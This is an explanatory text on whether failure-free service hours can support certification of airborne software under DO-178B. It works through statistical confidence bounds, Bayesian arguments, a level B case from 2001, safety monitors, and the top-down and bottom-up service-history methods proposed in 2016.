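### What failure-free hours can show

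Suppose software has run for T relevant hours without failing, and failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/T, the probability of a clean record would be less than 5 percent, so statisticians call 3/T the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

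In the invented landing example, 600,000 flight hours without a failure would give a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in 200,000 hours. But the corrected landing function ran for only 1,875 of those hours, which gives a bound of 1.6 × 10⁻³ per hour, or one failure in 625 hours. Both bounds are 3/T, where T is the number of hours counted. One failure during the period raises the bound to about 4.7/T. If crews report only one failure in three, the bound with no reported failures is 9/T.

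US airworthiness regulations use the term "extremely improbable" for events that should never happen in the lifetime of an aircraft type. According to Ferrell and Ferrell, engineers have historically taken this to mean a probability of 10⁻⁹ or less. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, an applicant would need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to accumulate them, and the software would have to remain unchanged throughout.

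The 10⁻⁹ target applies to failure conditions of aircraft systems, and DO-178B does not convert it into a failure rate for software. An applicant with good development evidence can therefore leave the software out of the probability calculation, but one with only service hours cannot, because service hours are evidence about a failure rate.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not show, in any practical amount of time, that highly critical software meets the very low failure rates required of it. They also considered running several separately written versions of a program and comparing the outputs. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and they argued that confirming this independence at such low failure rates would be just as impractical.

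In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor updates a prior belief as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software runs for T hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another t hours is T/(T + t). It has a 50 percent chance of surviving another T hours, and about a 9 percent chance of surviving another 10T hours. To be confident about a period much longer than the one observed, an assessor needs strong evidence from somewhere else.

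### Adding evidence from before service

Conservative Bayesian methods are intended to let an assessor include that other evidence without inventing a complete prior belief. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) develops one version. In a simple form of the method, the assessor states only the probability p that the software contains no fault that could make it fail in the intended use. The calculation assigns the remaining probability to whichever failure rate gives the worst forecast.

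After T hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another T hours is at least 2√p/(1 + √p). If p is 0.9, this minimum is 97.4 percent. For a further period ten times as long as the service history, the minimum is still about 93 percent, compared with 9 percent for the assessor who started with no opinion.

Most of this confidence comes from p, the probability that the software has no relevant fault. An assessor who puts p at 90 percent before the software enters service can already claim a 90 percent chance of survival over any period. The service history adds a few percentage points. The obvious grounds for a high p are careful development and thorough verification, which applicants turning to service history usually cannot document. There is also no agreed way to convert development records into a value of p. The method is a good answer to the claim that operating experience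 is worthless for critical software, but it helps applicants with strong design assurance more than those without it.

### The conflict over reliability models

The committee that wrote DO-178B wanted to set numerical requirements for the probability of errors remaining after verification. It examined the available estimation methods and concluded that their results did not warrant enough confidence. Section 12.3.4 therefore gives no guidance on software error rates. An applicant may still propose and justify a reliability model in the PSAC.

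Yet the next section of DO-178B, on service history, relies on the planned and actual error rates in statements j and k. Ferrell and Ferrell note that the definition of service history closely resembles the standard engineering definition of reliability, which is a product's ability to perform a required function under stated conditions for a stated time. They say DO-178B's position on reliability has led to "a virtual moratorium" on even exploring reliability models. In their view, the committee avoided the contradiction by letting credit for service history depend on qualitative judgements of relevance and sufficiency. Removing the contradiction is first on their list of needed work.

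The committee was cautious because a software failure rate depends on how the software is used, and because reliability models make assumptions that vendors seldom satisfy. Software does not wear out, and a given version normally responds the same way to the same inputs and internal state, so any randomness in its failures comes mainly from the situations in which it is used. The Ferrells adapt a list of the models' assumptions for service history from a 1997 paper by Alan Wood: vendors repair defects immediately and perfectly, nobody adds code during the service period, all reports come from similar use, and every hour of execution is equally likely to reveal a defect.

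Choosing among the models is also difficult. Mutuel and colleagues note that several may fit the same data equally well, but the conclusions depend on which one the analyst chooses. In 2016, they judged that the models had improved since the 2002 research, but that the question of confidence was still open because there were no agreed performance requirements.

Distrust of software reliability models also explains why committees could not agree on minimum periods of service history. According to Ferrell and Ferrell, the proposals put to SC-190, an RTCA committee, came from the field of software reliability, which some people did not consider mature.

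A minimum service history set by engineering judgement does not rely on the models, but it may have little statistical weight. Ferrell and Ferrell summarise a 1995 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory scheme for commercial software in safety systems. For the highest category, the suggested minimum is more than a year of operation without severe errors at two or more independent locations. Two locations running continuously for a year each would accumulate 17,520 hours, which bounds the failure rate at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That record may be a sensible condition for considering a product, but it is far too short to demonstrate an extremely low failure rate.

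### Objectives that operation cannot satisfy

DO-178B divides its objectives among planning, development, verification, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority. Ferrell and Ferrell find that service history bears on only two of these areas. It directly concerns configuration management, including problem reporting, and partly verifies the code, because the code has run.

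Verification accounts for about 60 percent of the objectives. The Ferrells argue that operation resembles several kinds of testing, including stress, random and regression testing, the last of which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Operation also exposes the software to real inputs, whereas engineers in a laboratory may make wrong assumptions about them.

Running a program cannot replace all of verification, because many of the objectives concern reviews of requirements, design and source code. Ten years of successful flights do not show that the test procedures were correct or that the architecture was consistent. Some functions may also never have run in service. The Ferrells observe that if a coverage analysis could identify these functions, the applicant could direct additional tests at them, and the length of the history would no longer matter. They found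 no guidance on how to do such an analysis.

Service history has no equivalent for the original planning, development and quality assurance. An applicant can try to fill these gaps with surviving vendor records, such as requirements documents, design data and test results. Ferrell and Ferrell recommend paying particular attention to tests of error handling and performance. Trends in the problem reports provide indirect evidence about the process. A burst of problems after every release suggests that the vendor does not retest its changes well, and faults that remain unresolved for years are another bad sign.

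SC-190 and the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), which brings together authorities from Europe, Canada and the United States, both tried to work out which objectives an applicant could satisfy with service history. They drew up tables that marked each objective as fully or partly satisfied, but neither attempt won general acceptance. Ferrell and Ferrell went through the tables again, hoping that the committees had overlooked something. They concluded that the underlying problem was that nobody can quantify what a development process contributes, which leaves no way to work out how many hours of operation equal a design review.

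The standard for airborne electronic hardware, DO-254, is stricter about service experience. Ferrell and Ferrell reported that an applicant who claims service experience for level A or B hardware has to provide additional design assurance, and they recommended the same requirement for software.

### A level B case from 2001

Ferrell and Ferrell recorded only the main facts of a successful service history argument for level B software, described at the FAA's conference in June 2001. The system had ten years of data from about 280 aircraft, with complete documentation of roughly 75,000 service hours and three well-defined updates. It was not critical to flight, and an independent monitor checked it. Without the monitor, the software would have been level A.

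The Ferrells do not give the number of failures. If there were none, and all 75,000 hours were relevant, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in 25,000 hours. European guidance on large aeroplanes sets an upper limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for the hazardous failure conditions of level B. The bound is 400 times higher, and an applicant would need 30 million failure-free hours to lower it to that limit.

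The service hours alone therefore could not have been sufficient evidence. The monitor limited the effects of a software failure, and the updates were few and well defined, so it was practical to determine which hours belonged to which version. The hours were also completely documented, which removed one of the usual reasons for doubting a failure rate. However, the average of about 270 hours per aircraft over ten years is surprisingly low, and the Ferrells do not explain whether it refers to flight time, the system's running time or something else.

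The applicant argued that the system complied with the regulations, rather than trying to match its service history to individual objectives. This avoids the problem that caused the committees' tables to fail, because the regulations address whether the system performs its intended function safely. But the applicant must then show directly that the system meets the regulations' safety requirements. Ferrell and Ferrell consider this extremely difficult, because no commercially accepted software reliability model comes close to 10⁻⁹.

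Under the FAA's later *AC 20-171*, an applicant who proposed an alternative to DO-178B as a whole had to show that it provided the same level of assurance. The applicant could therefore use this route only to organise the evidence differently, not to offer weaker evidence in place of the objectives.

### Partitioning, wrappers and monitors

The monitor in the 2001 case is an example of using system design to compensate for uncertainty about software. Ferrell and Ferrell list several such measures:

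- partitioning, which prevents a failure in a less critical function from affecting a critical one;
- wrappers, which can block functions the system does not need as well as filter inputs;
- safety monitors, such as checks that an output is credible, or redundant processors that check each other;
- external monitors, such as a watchdog timer that detects when a program has stopped responding.

A monitor can make a modest service record much more useful. If the software fails at up to 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the monitor misses one failure in 400, the rate of undetected failures is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁹ per hour would require a monitor that misses no more than one failure in 40,000.

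This calculation depends on knowing how often the monitor misses the failures that actually occur. A watchdog timer detects a program that stops, but not one that keeps running and displays the wrong altitude. If engineers built the monitor from the same mistaken requirement as the software, it may fail to flag the software's wrong output. The applicant therefore needs evidence that the monitor is independent, and service history may not provide it if the monitor rarely had to act.

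These measures also create new work, because a wrapper is new code, which Ferrell and Ferrell think authorities should treat like any other software under development. Additional protection can make a system more complex and possibly less safe, and some systems have no suitable place for it. If the software calculates something that no other part of the aircraft can check, a partition will protect other functions but will not correct a wrong result. The Ferrells conclude that service history may be inappropriate for highly critical systems.

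### Two methods from the 2016 study

Mutuel and colleagues proposed two ways for an applicant to decide whether its history was good enough. The first, which they call bottom-up, is a detailed procedure that follows the existing standards. The applicant considers how critical, complex and novel the product is, and how its failures affect users. It then compares the environments, checks the quality of the data and fits a reliability model. If the answer at almost any stage is negative, the applicant reconsiders whether the history is suitable.

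Most paths through this procedure end with the applicant discarding the history, largely because companies do not collect enough detail. Even an applicant that reaches the last stage has no agreed measure of how well a model must fit the data, and no rule linking that fit to a minimum number of hours.

The procedure also restricts the software level. According to Mutuel and colleagues, the best results from software reliability models are around one failure in a million hours, which they think might help support claims below level C. Level D does not require an applicant to measure how thoroughly its tests exercised the structure of the code, which suits a commercial product whose source code the vendor will not release. Mutuel and colleagues found the approach unacceptable at level C. They also reported that certification projects were considering service experience only for level D hardware,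 and were not considering software service history at all.

The second method, called top-down, treats the product as part of a system and assigns it a minimum service period. The calculation uses the highest acceptable probability of the system failure condition, P, and the reused component's contribution to that condition, C. The applicant has to show no more than one failure in C/P hours. If C is one thousandth and P is 10⁻⁹, the period is one million hours.

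The table compares the resulting minimum periods with the hours needed for the 95 percent bound. The probabilities are the upper limits in the European guidance for large aeroplanes.

| Software level | Upper limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for a 95% bound at that limit | Minimum period in the top-down method (equivalent flight hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | More than 1,000,000 |
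| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | More than 10,000 |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | More than 100 |
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | More than 1 |
| E | None | None | None |

The periods in the last column are 3,000 times shorter than those in the previous column. C accounts for a factor of 1,000 of that difference, since the published figures match a contribution of one thousandth at every level. Mutuel and colleagues say they derived the figures from statistics on transport aircraft, but warn that an applicant may find C difficult to justify and that producing a value would not guarantee acceptance. If the component contributes a tenth of the risk instead of a thousandth, the level A period rises to 100 million hours.

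The remaining factor of three arises because the method does not require 95 percent confidence. Software with a failure rate three times the component's limit still has about a 20 percent chance of passing the test, which allows at most one failure. The method also assumes, for lack of better statistics, that design faults occur as often as random faults. This is a large assumption for software, because every copy contains the same design faults.

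The top-down method requires more than a minimum number of service hours. At level A, the product must perform only its intended function, without any fault or failure. The applicant needs a description of the product's inputs, outputs, internal parts and control loops, along with a less detailed description developed independently. At level B, the method allows a limited number of known minor faults, but no functions beyond the intended one. These conditions would exclude many general-purpose commercial products, whatever their service record. At levels C and D, the product may have other functions and the descriptions can be simpler.

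Under this scheme, the software in the 2001 case had enough service hours for level B but less than a tenth of those required for level A, so whether its history was sufficient would have depended on its monitor. The comparison is hypothetical, because industry had not adopted the method when Mutuel and colleagues published it. They said that using it in certification would require changes to the guidelines and more research on how to justify and apply the classifications.
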